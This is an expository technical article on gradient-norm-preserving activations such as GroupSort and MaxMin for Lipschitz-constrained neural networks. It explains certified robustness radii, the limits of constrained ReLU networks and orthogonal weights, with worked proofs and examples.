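# Gradient-norm-preserving activations: GroupSort, MaxMin and Householder

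## Background: Lipschitz constraints, gradients and certified accuracy

A gradient-norm-preserving activation is a nonlinear function in a neural network that leaves the length of the gradient unchanged. The gradient is the signal that training sends backwards through the network to adjust it. Researchers developed these activations for networks with a proven limit on how much the output can change when the input changes, because common activations work badly under that limit.

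Each layer of a neural network multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation. The usual activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The limit matters because a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip a classifier's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, to two independent groups in 2013 and 2014. Many defences followed, but they often held only until someone wrote or tuned a better attack. A certifiable defence proves, for a given input, that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. A solver can provide such a proof, but exact verification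 of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which in practice rules out large ones. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, works with any model, but it needs many evaluations and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a deterministic guarantee from a single evaluation.

### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

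‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The bars stand for Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f), which is the steepest slope the function has anywhere. The function 3x has constant 3, the absolute value has constant 1, and x² has none on the whole real line because it keeps getting steeper. The output of a 1-Lipschitz function never moves further than its input.

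Networks are chains of functions, and the property survives chaining. If g comes first and f second, then f stretches the distance between g(x₁) and g(x₂) by at most Lip(f), and g had already stretched the original distance by at most Lip(g). So

Lip(f ∘ g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g).

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product is 1 however many layers there are, and the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants also bounds the slope of an ordinary network, but usually too loosely to be useful. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measured this looseness on a small network trained without any constraint. The bound they computed layer by layer was about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find. That gradient underestimates the true constant, so 40 probably overstates the gap, but even a bound ten times too large would give a guarantee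 of little use. This is the reason for constraining each layer from the start of training. The constraint sets a Lipschitz budget, the largest slope it allows, and the difficulty is then making the network use that budget.

### Spectral norm and orthogonal layers

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b depends only on W, because the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the singular values of W. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so it is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

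Holding every spectral norm at 1 makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but its true Lipschitz constant can be smaller than 1. For example, if a matrix A keeps the first coordinate and halves the second, and a matrix B halves the first and keeps the second, each has spectral norm 1. Applying both halves every input, so the true constant of the pair is 1/2, while the product of their spectral norms gives a bound of 1.

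An orthogonal layer avoids this. A square matrix W is orthogonal when WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is the transpose and I the identity matrix. Its singular values all equal one, and it preserves length because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖². A product of orthogonal square matrices is also orthogonal, so it preserves length however many matrices are multiplied. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the two rectangular cases. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, WᵀW = I preserves every length. If it has fewer outputs than inputs, the condition becomes WWᵀ = I, and the layer maps some directions to zero and preserves length in directions orthogonal to those.

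Requiring orthogonal weight matrices does not rule out useful networks in the case that matters most here. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) consider single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere (that is, except on a set of zero volume). They prove that one can replace every weight matrix in such a network with one whose singular values are all 1, without changing the function the network computes.

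### Why gradients can only shrink

Activations are nonlinear, so a matrix can describe them only near a given input. The Jacobian J of a layer is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a linear layer, J is W. For an elementwise activation, which acts on each unit separately, J is a diagonal matrix with the slope at each unit on the diagonal. ReLU and the other piecewise linear activations have no derivative at their kinks, but the kinks have zero volume, so we can ignore them here. The Jacobian of a 1-Lipschitz layer has spectral norm at most 1 wherever it exists.

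Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, and the algorithm computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the output. It then carries that vector back, multiplying by one transposed Jacobian per layer. For three layers,

gradient at the input = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ J₃ᵀ g.

A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so each step obeys

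‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ ‖J‖ ‖g‖ ≤ ‖g‖.

In a network of 1-Lipschitz layers, the gradient's length stays the same or shrinks at each layer during backpropagation, so small losses compound. If each of 20 layers preserves 95 per cent of the length, about 36 per cent reaches the input.

Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this gradient norm attenuation. Layers near the input receive a weak signal and learn slowly. The attenuation also limits which functions the network can compute. For a network with a single output, backpropagating the number 1 from the output gives the network's gradient with respect to its input, and the length of that gradient is the network's slope at that input. The slope can equal 1 only if every layer preserves the length of the backpropagated vector, so a single lossy layer prevents a slope of 1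 at that input.

A layer is gradient norm preserving, or GNP, if

‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖

for every gradient g that can arrive at it. Li and colleagues adopt a slightly stricter version, which demands the equality for every vector g of the right size. They do so because strict GNP layers chain without further checks: a stack of them is GNP too. A strict GNP layer is automatically 1-Lipschitz, and if it has as many outputs as inputs its Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix. With fewer outputs than inputs the condition is JJᵀ = I, so a layer can throw information away on the forward pass and still return the gradient at full length. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot meet the strict version, since its transposed Jacobian maps into a smaller space and must send some vectors to zero. Only the looser definition can cover it.

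Orthogonal weights preserve the gradient norm through the linear layers, but the activations must preserve it too. ReLU has slope zero at every negative unit, so it sets that part of the gradient to zero. Sorting activations such as GroupSort and MaxMin only reorder their inputs, so they preserve the gradient norm.

### From margin to certified radius

The margin of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. In a 1-Lipschitz network with Euclidean distances, an input with margin M keeps its predicted class under every perturbation shorter than

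M / √2.

Tsuzuku and colleagues gave an early statement of the rule, and Li and colleagues proved it for general norms. The proof for the Euclidean case is short. If the input to a 1-Lipschitz network moves by a distance ε, the vector of scores moves by at most ε. To change the prediction, this movement must close the gap between the top score and another score. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the other by ε/√2 each, which reduces the gap by √2·ε. If the margin is larger than that, the prediction stays the same.

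If the network is L-Lipschitz instead, the radius is M / (√2·L). A larger L does not by itself increase the radius, because doubling all the scores doubles both the margin M and L. Papers can therefore use L = 1. When the Lipschitz bound uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest coordinate, the divisor has 2 in place of √2 in the proof by Li and colleagues.

A prediction with a margin of 0.30 has a certified radius of 0.30/√2 = 0.212. This covers the standard test radius for small colour images, 36/255 (0.141), but not the next radius in common use, 72/255 (0.282). There may still be no adversarial example within 0.282, because the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction.

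A large margin certifies robustness only when a Lipschitz constant of the network is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. The margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

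### Certified accuracy, datasets and radii

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the predicted class. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy. The definition requires correctness as well as a proof because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong. Since a certificate may understate the true radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack of size up to ε.

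Before the GNP networks, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) certified networks by a different method, optimising a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Its large CIFAR-10 network reached 59.76 per cent clean accuracy and 50.60 per cent certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (reported as errors of 40.24 and 49.40 per cent), so about 9 per cent of images were classified correctly but not certified.

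The test sets contain labelled images. MNIST has small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, and ImageNet, the largest, has a thousand classes and full-sized photographs. Wong and colleagues used radius 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues kept both. Later work on the CIFAR sets adds 72/255 and 108/255. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) treats 108/255 as the demanding case. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) goes up to radius 1.

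| Radius | Decimal value | Margin a 1-Lipschitz network needs |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 |

The radii are written as fractions of 255 because computers store images as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, it changes each by about two thirds of a level, far too little to see. A perturbation of length 1 spread over an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by almost the same amount, so the two radii differ less in difficulty than in size. Certified accuracy at these small radii does not measure robustness to larger changes, such as a rotated or repainted object.

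The proof also holds only if the program computes the constant correctly. The power method, a common way to estimate the spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one published certifier in which a model appeared certifiably robust on 98.42 per cent of MNIST at radius 1.58, although the auditors could find adversarial examples inside that radius.

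### What lost slope costs

A network that cannot reach slope 1 produces smaller margins and therefore smaller certified radii. Suppose there are two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score F, positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary between them. The certified radius is then |F|. At an input 0.30 from the boundary, |F| is at most 0.30, and it reaches that value only if F has slope 1 all the way from the boundary. A network with slope 0.6 along that path can certify a radius of only 0.18, although the true distance is still 0.30. Dividing by 0.6 would recover the full radius, but this requires a proof that the slope exceeds 0.6 nowhere, and the layer-by-layer bound proves only that it does not exceed 1. Brau and colleagues point out that the ideal score, the distance to the boundary, has slope exactly 1 almost everywhere, so an attenuating network cannot represent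 the function that gives the best possible certificate. More training data would not obviously help. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, observe that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it.

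## ReLU and the absolute value function: where the slope is lost

The absolute value function |x| is the simplest example of a function that no ReLU network, of any depth, can compute if every weight matrix must have spectral norm at most 1. Its slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so a network that computes it must have the maximum slope the constraint allows everywhere except at zero. Without the constraint, a ReLU network needs only two hidden units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

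### One hidden layer reaches slope 1/2

A network with a single number as input, n hidden ReLU units and one output computes

f(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + uₙ ReLU(wₙx + bₙ) + c.

Its first weight matrix is a single column w and its second a single row u. The spectral norm of a one-column or one-row matrix is its Euclidean length, so the constraint reads ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The two-unit network for |x| has w = (1, −1) and u = (1, 1), both of length √2, and therefore breaks it. Dividing each vector by √2 repairs this and gives

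f(x) = (1/√2) ReLU(x/√2) + (1/√2) ReLU(−x/√2) = |x|/2.

At any x, one of the two units is inactive, and its weight accounts for half the squared length of each weight vector. The active unit contributes a slope of 1/√2 · 1/√2 = 1/2.

Other weights or more units do no better. Suppose f has slope a at some point to the right of zero and slope −a at some point to the left. A unit adds uᵢwᵢ to the slope wherever it is active and nothing elsewhere. Let R be the set of units active only at the right-hand point, L those active only at the left-hand point, and B those active at both. Then

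a = Σ_R uᵢwᵢ + Σ_B uᵢwᵢ,

−a = Σ_L uᵢwᵢ + Σ_B uᵢwᵢ.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

2a = Σ_R uᵢwᵢ − Σ_L uᵢwᵢ.

The units in B have dropped out because they add the same slope on both sides of the bend. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖u‖‖w‖ ≤ 1, so a ≤ 1/2.

The same subtraction works for any two points, so the slopes of such a network can't differ by more than 1. The network can have slopes of 1 and 0, as ReLU does, or 1/2 and −1/2, but not 1 and −1. On the interval from −1 to 1, no network of this kind approximates |x| better than |x|/2 + 1/4, which is off by 1/4 at the centre and at both ends.

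Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*, prove a stronger version that counts every kink. The absolute changes of slope in a network with one hidden layer, summed over the whole line, cannot exceed the same sum for its activation. That sum is 1 for ReLU and 2 for |x|, so such a ReLU network cannot represent |x|. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, so it also covers other norms.

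### A second hidden layer helps a little

The limit of 1/2 holds only for one hidden layer. In a counterexample with two hidden layers, the first has three units with weights (1, −1, 2)/√6. The third unit's bias is large enough to keep it active over the interval of interest, so its output there is affine in x. The second hidden layer has two units, with weight rows (2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, 2, −2)/3, and biases that cancel the constant from the third unit. These rows are orthogonal and have length 1, so the matrix has spectral norm 1. The output weights are (1, 1)/√2.

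For positive x, the two units of the second layer receive 2x/√6 and −x/√6, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. For negative x, the first unit receives the negative value and the second receives the positive one. The output is |x|/√3, which has a slope of magnitude 0.577 instead of 0.5.

Anil and colleagues measured how much depth helps using a cone of slope 1, a version of |x| with many inputs. They trained each network to maximize the difference between its value at the centre of a sphere of radius 1 and its average value on the sphere. No 1-Lipschitz function can score above 1, and the cone scores exactly 1. With 128 inputs, ReLU networks scored 0.51 at three layers and 0.60 at seven. With 512 inputs, they scored 0.46 and 0.49 respectively.

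### Why slope 1 everywhere forces a linear function

Anil and colleagues also prove that a nonlinear ReLU network cannot have the full slope almost everywhere, however many layers it has. Their theorem covers networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that are elementwise, 1-Lipschitz and monotone (never rising in one place and falling in another). If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

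The proof starts at the output and removes one hidden layer at a time. Let v be the weights of the last layer, a single vector because there is one output. At a given input, let D be the diagonal matrix of activation slopes in the last hidden layer, with entries dᵢ. Backpropagation multiplies v by D and then by the transposed Jacobians of the earlier layers, none of which can lengthen a vector. So

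‖gradient‖ ≤ ‖Dv‖ ≤ ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

If the gradient has length 1, every quantity in this chain equals 1. In particular

‖v‖² − ‖Dv‖² = Σ (1 − dᵢ²) vᵢ² = 0.

Every |dᵢ| is at most 1, so no term of the sum is negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each unit therefore either has vᵢ = 0 and no effect on the output, or has slope 1 or −1. An increasing activation cannot have slope −1, so every unit that affects the output must have slope 1.

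This holds at almost every input. For a unit with vᵢ ≠ 0, let zᵢ be the input to its activation φ. The difference φ(zᵢ) − zᵢ has zero gradient almost everywhere, and a Lipschitz function with zero gradient almost everywhere is constant. So the activation only adds a constant to this unit. (A decreasing activation also flips the sign, and the same argument applies.) In a ReLU network, this means the unit is active at every input.

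The output is therefore a linear function of the last hidden layer's input. Multiplying that layer's weight matrix by v gives a single vector of length at most 1, so a network with one fewer hidden layer computes the same function and meets the same conditions. Repeating this step removes every activation and leaves a linear function. Since |x| has slope of size 1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, no network of this kind can compute it.

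The proof uses each assumption about the activation. Because the activation is elementwise, D is diagonal and the sum splits into one term per unit. An activation that mixes units, such as MaxMin, can have an orthogonal Jacobian that changes from one region to another, and a MaxMin network with two hidden units fits |x| exactly. Monotonicity excludes slope −1. Without monotonicity, the absolute value would qualify as an activation, and one unit would be enough to fit |x|.

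The gradient condition matters just as much, because constrained ReLU networks can compute nonlinear functions such as |x|/2 and ReLU itself. The proof also relies on the whole gradient passing through every activation. A residual layer adds its input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the ReLU. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives step sizes at which such layers stay 1-Lipschitz.

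Neumayer and colleagues show that networks with ReLU or similar activations cannot escape the theorem by having slope 1 on most of their domain and a little less on the rest. Their result covers activations with slope 1 on a single interval and slopes smaller than some fixed c < 1 everywhere else. A norm-constrained network with such an activation is piecewise linear, and at most one of its linear pieces has a gradient of length 1. It therefore cannot represent |x|, which has two such pieces, or soft thresholding, which is flat around zero and has slope 1 on either side.

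For a two-class classifier, whose ideal score is the distance to the decision boundary, this means a ReLU network can match the ideal on at most one linear piece. Both results concern a slope of exactly 1 and don't show how close to 1 a deep network can come on the remaining pieces.

### The earlier result for the ∞-norm

A limit on how close the network can come was already known for a different norm. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) constrained the ∞-norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This norm is the most a matrix can stretch a vector when the vector's size is its largest coordinate in absolute value.

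Along a straight line through the network's input space, the relevant quantity is the sum of all absolute changes of slope plus the absolute slope at each far end of the line. This total is 2 for a function with constant slope 1, since each end contributes 1. For |x| it is 4, because the slope also jumps by 2 at zero.

Applying ReLU to a function never increases this total. The total of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and the absolute weights in a row add up to at most the ∞-norm. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest total by at most its norm. If the norms of all the layers multiply to k, the network's total is at most 2k. Reaching 4 requires k ≥ 2 at any depth, and the two-unit network for |x| has exactly k = 2. Functions that bend more often need a larger k, and no finite k is enough for sin x, which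 is 1-Lipschitz but bends infinitely many times. Neumayer and colleagues conclude that ReLU networks with ∞-norm constraints are not universal approximators of 1-Lipschitz functions.

Huster and colleagues also claim that their limit holds for spectral norms, arguing that the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its ∞-norm. This is false in general, since a column with two entries of 1 has ∞-norm 1 and spectral norm √2. The limit also fails for spectral norms. The network above with two hidden layers, multiplied by √3, computes |x| with spectral norms whose product is √3, about 1.73, which is below 2.

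### The layerwise bound is the source of the trouble

Unconstrained ReLU networks fit |x| easily. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) trained unconstrained networks on samples of |x| from 20 random starting points and computed their exact Lipschitz constants. The ReLU networks had an average true constant of 1.15, close to the ideal 1, while the product of their layer norms averaged 3.12. For GroupSort networks, the averages were 1.01 and 1.62. The theorem of Anil and colleagues is thus about networks constrained layer by layer.

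The product of a network's spectral norms can greatly overestimate its Lipschitz constant. In *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a tent-shaped function on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises with slope 1 to the middle and then falls with slope −1. It needs only two ReLU units, which are never active together, but the spectral norms count both units at once and multiply to 2. Applying the same network to the output leaves the function unchanged, because its values lie between 0 and 1/2, where the tent is the identity. Each copy still doubles the bound, so ten copies give a bound of 1,024 for a function with Lipschitz constant 1.

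Shi and colleagues replace the spectral norm with one that leaves out combinations of units with exactly opposite weights and biases, which gives the correct value of 1 for the absolute value function. They prove that deep ReLU networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy while the product of these norms stays fixed.

Huster and colleagues had tried another remedy, bounding two consecutive layers together. This also gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the two-unit network that computes |x|. On MNIST, again with ReLU, it gave stronger certificates against ℓ∞ perturbations than the product of the layerwise bounds did. But the paired bound is still loose for functions that oscillate.

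Computing the exact Lipschitz constant would avoid the problem, but it takes too long to do during training. Splittgerber's algorithm had not finished after 12 hours on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 24 units. Since training needs a bound at every step, Splittgerber expects the layerwise product to remain one of the most common choices. ReLU is a poor activation for networks trained with that bound.

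### What constrained ReLU networks do in training

Suppose half the units in each layer of a ReLU network are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over the units. Each layer then removes half of the gradient's squared norm. After ten layers, 1/1,024 of the squared norm is left, so the norm is 1/32 of its original value. A network can avoid this by keeping more units active, but a unit that is always active is linear and doesn't help the network represent nonlinear functions.

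Anil and colleagues observed this trade-off on MNIST. They trained ReLU and GroupSort classifiers with orthogonal weights, scaled so that the Lipschitz constant could be at most 10, and computed the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian, which is the steepest slope, at each training image. The GroupSort network came close to 10, while the steepest slope they observed in the ReLU network was nearer to 8. The Jacobian's singular values all lay between 4 and 8 for ReLU and between 9 and 10 for GroupSort. Because only the bound of 10 is proven, the ReLU network's certified radii are a fifth shorter than they would be with a proven bound of 8.

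They also counted how often each ReLU unit was positive over the training images. Without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no unit was positive on more than 40 per cent of them. The smaller the allowed Lipschitz constant, the more often the units were positive. In the worst case, about 10 per cent of units were positive on every image, and so acted as linear units on the training data.

The lost slope may not harm a classifier, since a classifier need not have slope 1 everywhere. Anil and colleagues note that many practical tasks do not require it, and that it is unclear how the always-active units affect what the network can represent. In their MNIST comparison, a ReLU network with orthogonal weights misclassified 1.54 per cent of the test images and an unconstrained one 1.61 per cent, so the constraint did not reduce ordinary accuracy on this easy dataset.

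Huster and colleagues calculated that 95 per cent of MNIST images lie at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, so some classifier could certify them at radius 2.03, though they expect the classifier in their proof to generalise badly. Their ReLU networks, trained with a penalty on the product of spectral norms, stayed well below that level even on the training images, and extra layers helped only mildly. This looks like a limit on what the networks can represent, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of ReLU from that of weights with singular values below 1, because they did not train the same networks with a different activation.

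## GroupSort and MaxMin: sorting instead of clipping

The GroupSort activation divides a layer's units into equal-sized groups and sorts the values within each group. Unlike ReLU, it discards no values. Anil and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as their theorem about constrained ReLU networks. The theorem does not apply to GroupSort because GroupSort mixes the units of a group.

Take a layer of six units with the values (3, −1, 0.5, 2, −2, 1):

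| Activation | Group size | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | (3, 0, 0.5, 2, 0, 1) |
| MaxMin | 2 | (3, −1, 2, 0.5, 1, −2) |
| GroupSort | 3 | (3, 0.5, −1, 2, 1, −2) |
| FullSort | 6 | (3, 2, 1, 0.5, −1, −2) |

MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, so it replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum. FullSort puts the whole layer into one group. The table uses descending order to match the name MaxMin, whereas Anil and colleagues sort in ascending order. The order makes no difference, because the next weight matrix can reverse it.

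### The Jacobian is a permutation matrix

If no two values in a group are equal, a small enough change to the input leaves their order unchanged. Near such an input, GroupSort only moves values to new positions. For a pair (a₁, a₂), the Jacobian of MaxMin is

[1 0; 0 1] if a₁ > a₂, and [0 1; 1 0] if a₁ < a₂,

where the semicolon separates the rows. The Jacobian of the whole layer has one such block per group and zeros elsewhere. It is a permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and each column. Every permutation matrix satisfies PᵀP = I, so GroupSort meets even the strict definition of gradient norm preservation. Inputs with ties have zero volume, like the kinks of ReLU.

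Suppose the pair is (−1, 3) and the gradient from the layer above is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. MaxMin swaps the pair on the forward pass, so on the backward pass it swaps the gradient's entries and returns (0.8, 0.6), also of length 1. ReLU would set the first entry to zero, because the first unit is negative, and return (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8.

### Sorting never increases a distance

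GroupSort is also 1-Lipschitz, and the proof needs no derivatives. It uses the rearrangement inequality, which states that the sum of products x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ is largest when the two lists are in the same order. For two numbers each, this follows from

(ac + bd) − (ad + bc) = (a − b)(c − d) ≥ 0 if a ≥ b and c ≥ d.

For longer lists, one can keep swapping pairs that are out of order, and no swap lowers the sum.

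Write x↓ for the sorted version of a vector x. Expanding the square gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y,

‖x↓ − y↓‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x↓·y↓,

because sorting does not change a vector's length. The rearrangement inequality gives x↓·y↓ ≥ x·y, so the second distance is at most the first. With several groups, the same argument holds in each, and adding the squared distances over the groups gives the result for the layer.

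Sorting can bring points closer together. The points (3, 1) and (0, 2) are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart, but their sorted versions, (3, 1) and (2, 0), are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The points (3, 1) and (1, 3) both sort to (3, 1). So GroupSort preserves distances only locally, between points whose values have the same order. A continuous activation that preserved all distances would have to be affine, so it would not make the network more expressive.

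### A network that computes |x| exactly

One hidden layer with two MaxMin units is enough to fit the function that defeats constrained ReLU networks:

1. The first weight matrix maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The output layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both weight matrices are vectors of length 1, (1, −1)/√2, so their spectral norms are 1. At x = −2, the pair is (−1.414, 1.414), the sorted pair is (1.414, −1.414), and the output is 2.828/√2 = 2. Unlike in the ReLU network for |x|/2, each unit contributes half the slope at every x.

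### The earlier form of MaxMin

The pairwise version is three years older than GroupSort. Chernodub and Nowicki (2016), in *Norm-preserving Orthogonal Permutation Linear Unit Activation Functions (OPLU)*, replaced pairs of units with their maximum and minimum to keep gradients from vanishing in very deep and recurrent networks, not to bound a Lipschitz constant. Other researchers had proposed starting training from orthogonal weight matrices, and Chernodub and Nowicki pointed out that common activations undo the benefit. They rejected the absolute value, which also preserves the gradient norm, because it is not monotone and, by their account, converges poorly.

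Chernodub and Nowicki tested OPLU only on a small scale. On MNIST they trained ten convolutional networks per activation, and mean accuracy was 99.06 per cent for OPLU, 99.10 for ReLU and 99.07 for tanh. They also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, to add two marked numbers in a long list. ReLU networks failed to learn this. OPLU did about as well as tanh on lists of 30 and 50 numbers. With 70 numbers, OPLU's best run was slightly better than tanh's, but its mean success rate was lower, 81.58 per cent against 90.46. With 100 numbers, no OPLU run succeeded, while the best tanh run reached 98.44 per cent. They could not explain the failure. Only the networks' initial weights were orthogonal, so the gradient's length could change once training had altered the weights.

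They considered groups larger than two but expected the extra dependence between units to cause overfitting.

### Absolute value, FullSort and ReLU as special cases

The choice between these activations affects width, depth and ease of training more than it affects what a network can compute. Anil and colleagues show this by writing the activations in terms of one another.

The construction for |x| above turns MaxMin into the absolute value, at the price of two units for one. The reverse direction uses the orthogonal matrix

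M = (1/√2) · [1 1; 1 −1],

which maps a pair (x, y) to its scaled sum and difference, ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2). The maximum and minimum of the pair are (x + y)/2 ± |x − y|/2, so only the difference needs an absolute value. To protect the sum, the network first adds a constant B, large enough to keep that entry positive everywhere on the domain:

MaxMin(x, y) = M · abs( M(x, y) + (B, 0) ) − (B/√2, B/√2).

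The paper's formula mistakenly subtracts √2·B from only the first entry. Every matrix in the construction has spectral norm 1, so on a bounded domain, networks with either activation compute the same functions under the spectral-norm constraint. The construction does not work under the ∞-norm constraint, because M has ∞-norm √2.

FullSort can reproduce MaxMin using biases. For example, adding (10, 10, 0, 0) to four units with values (3, −1, 0.5, 2) gives (13, 9, 0.5, 2). FullSort turns this into (13, 9, 2, 0.5), and subtracting the same biases leaves (3, −1, 2, 0.5), which is what MaxMin returns. The pairs stay separate as long as their biases differ by more than the largest possible gap between two inputs.

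Several MaxMin layers can also compute the same function as one FullSort layer. Anil and colleagues point to bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours. The weight matrices between layers only need to permute the units so that each layer compares new pairs. Sorting four values takes three layers. The first compares units 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the second compares 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the third compares 2 with 3. Longer lists need more layers, so FullSort can represent some functions in a much shallower network.

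MaxMin computes ReLU when one unit of a pair is the constant 0, since the maximum of (x, 0) is ReLU(x) and the minimum is −ReLU(−x). The next weight matrix can select the maximum without breaking the norm constraint, so a constrained MaxMin network can compute everything that a constrained ReLU network of half its width can. When x is negative, ReLU loses the gradient because sorting passes it at full length to the constant unit, which does not depend on the input.

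Picking the largest value from each group in the same way gives Maxout, an older activation that keeps the maximum and drops the rest.

### Folding space

Applying the absolute value to one coordinate folds space like a sheet of paper, along the hyperplane where that coordinate is zero. The fold brings distant points together but does not stretch the space. An orthogonal matrix and a bias before the fold can rotate and shift the space, so a network can fold along any hyperplane. MaxMin folds the plane of two units along the diagonal a₁ = a₂, placing (1, 3) on top of (3, 1).

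Folds multiply the number of linear pieces. On the line, folding at 0 gives |x|. Shifting the result by 1 and folding again gives ||x| − 1|, a curve shaped like a W, with slope 1 or −1 on all four pieces. In two dimensions, Anil and colleagues illustrate the idea with a pair of square pyramids that takes three folds. One way to build such a function is:

1. Fold the plane along the vertical axis and shift it, so that (x, y) becomes (s, y) with s = |x| − 2.
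2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates (s + y)/√2 and (s − y)/√2.
3. Fold along both new axes by taking the two absolute values.
4. Add the two results and divide by √2.

The output is (|s + y| + |s − y|)/2, which equals the larger of |s| and |y|. Its graph is a pair of upside-down pyramids with their tips at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Each of its eight flat faces has slope 1. After the last fold, a single linear function fits all eight faces.

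### Why the weights must be orthogonal too

A GNP activation cannot restore length that the weight matrices have removed. If W has singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it removes three quarters of the length of a gradient along the third singular direction. Orthogonal weights prevent this loss, and by the theorem of Anil and colleagues mentioned in the background, they do not reduce the network's ability to represent functions with slope 1 almost everywhere.

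The proof resembles the one for ReLU. Let u be the vector that backpropagation delivers to the output side of W. Write σⱼ for the singular values of W and uⱼ for the component of u along the matching singular direction. Then

‖Wᵀu‖² = Σ σⱼ² uⱼ².

No σⱼ exceeds 1, so u keeps its length only if uⱼ = 0 wherever σⱼ < 1. The gradient therefore has no component along any direction that W shrinks. Since small changes in those directions do not affect the output, Anil and colleagues raise the corresponding singular values to 1 and conclude that the function stays the same.

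The published argument changes one matrix at a time, and this step can fail when a singular value is zero. Suppose W keeps the first of two inputs and sets the second to zero, and the later layers compute the larger of |z₁| and |z₂|. The network then computes |x₁|, but replacing W with the identity matrix changes the function to the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Changing the later weights as well would restore |x₁| in this example, so the theorem may still hold, but the argument does not cover this case.

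### Björck orthonormalization and spectral normalization

To keep the weights orthogonal during training, Anil and colleagues use an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Its simplest version repeats the step

A ← (3/2) A − (1/2) A AᵀA.

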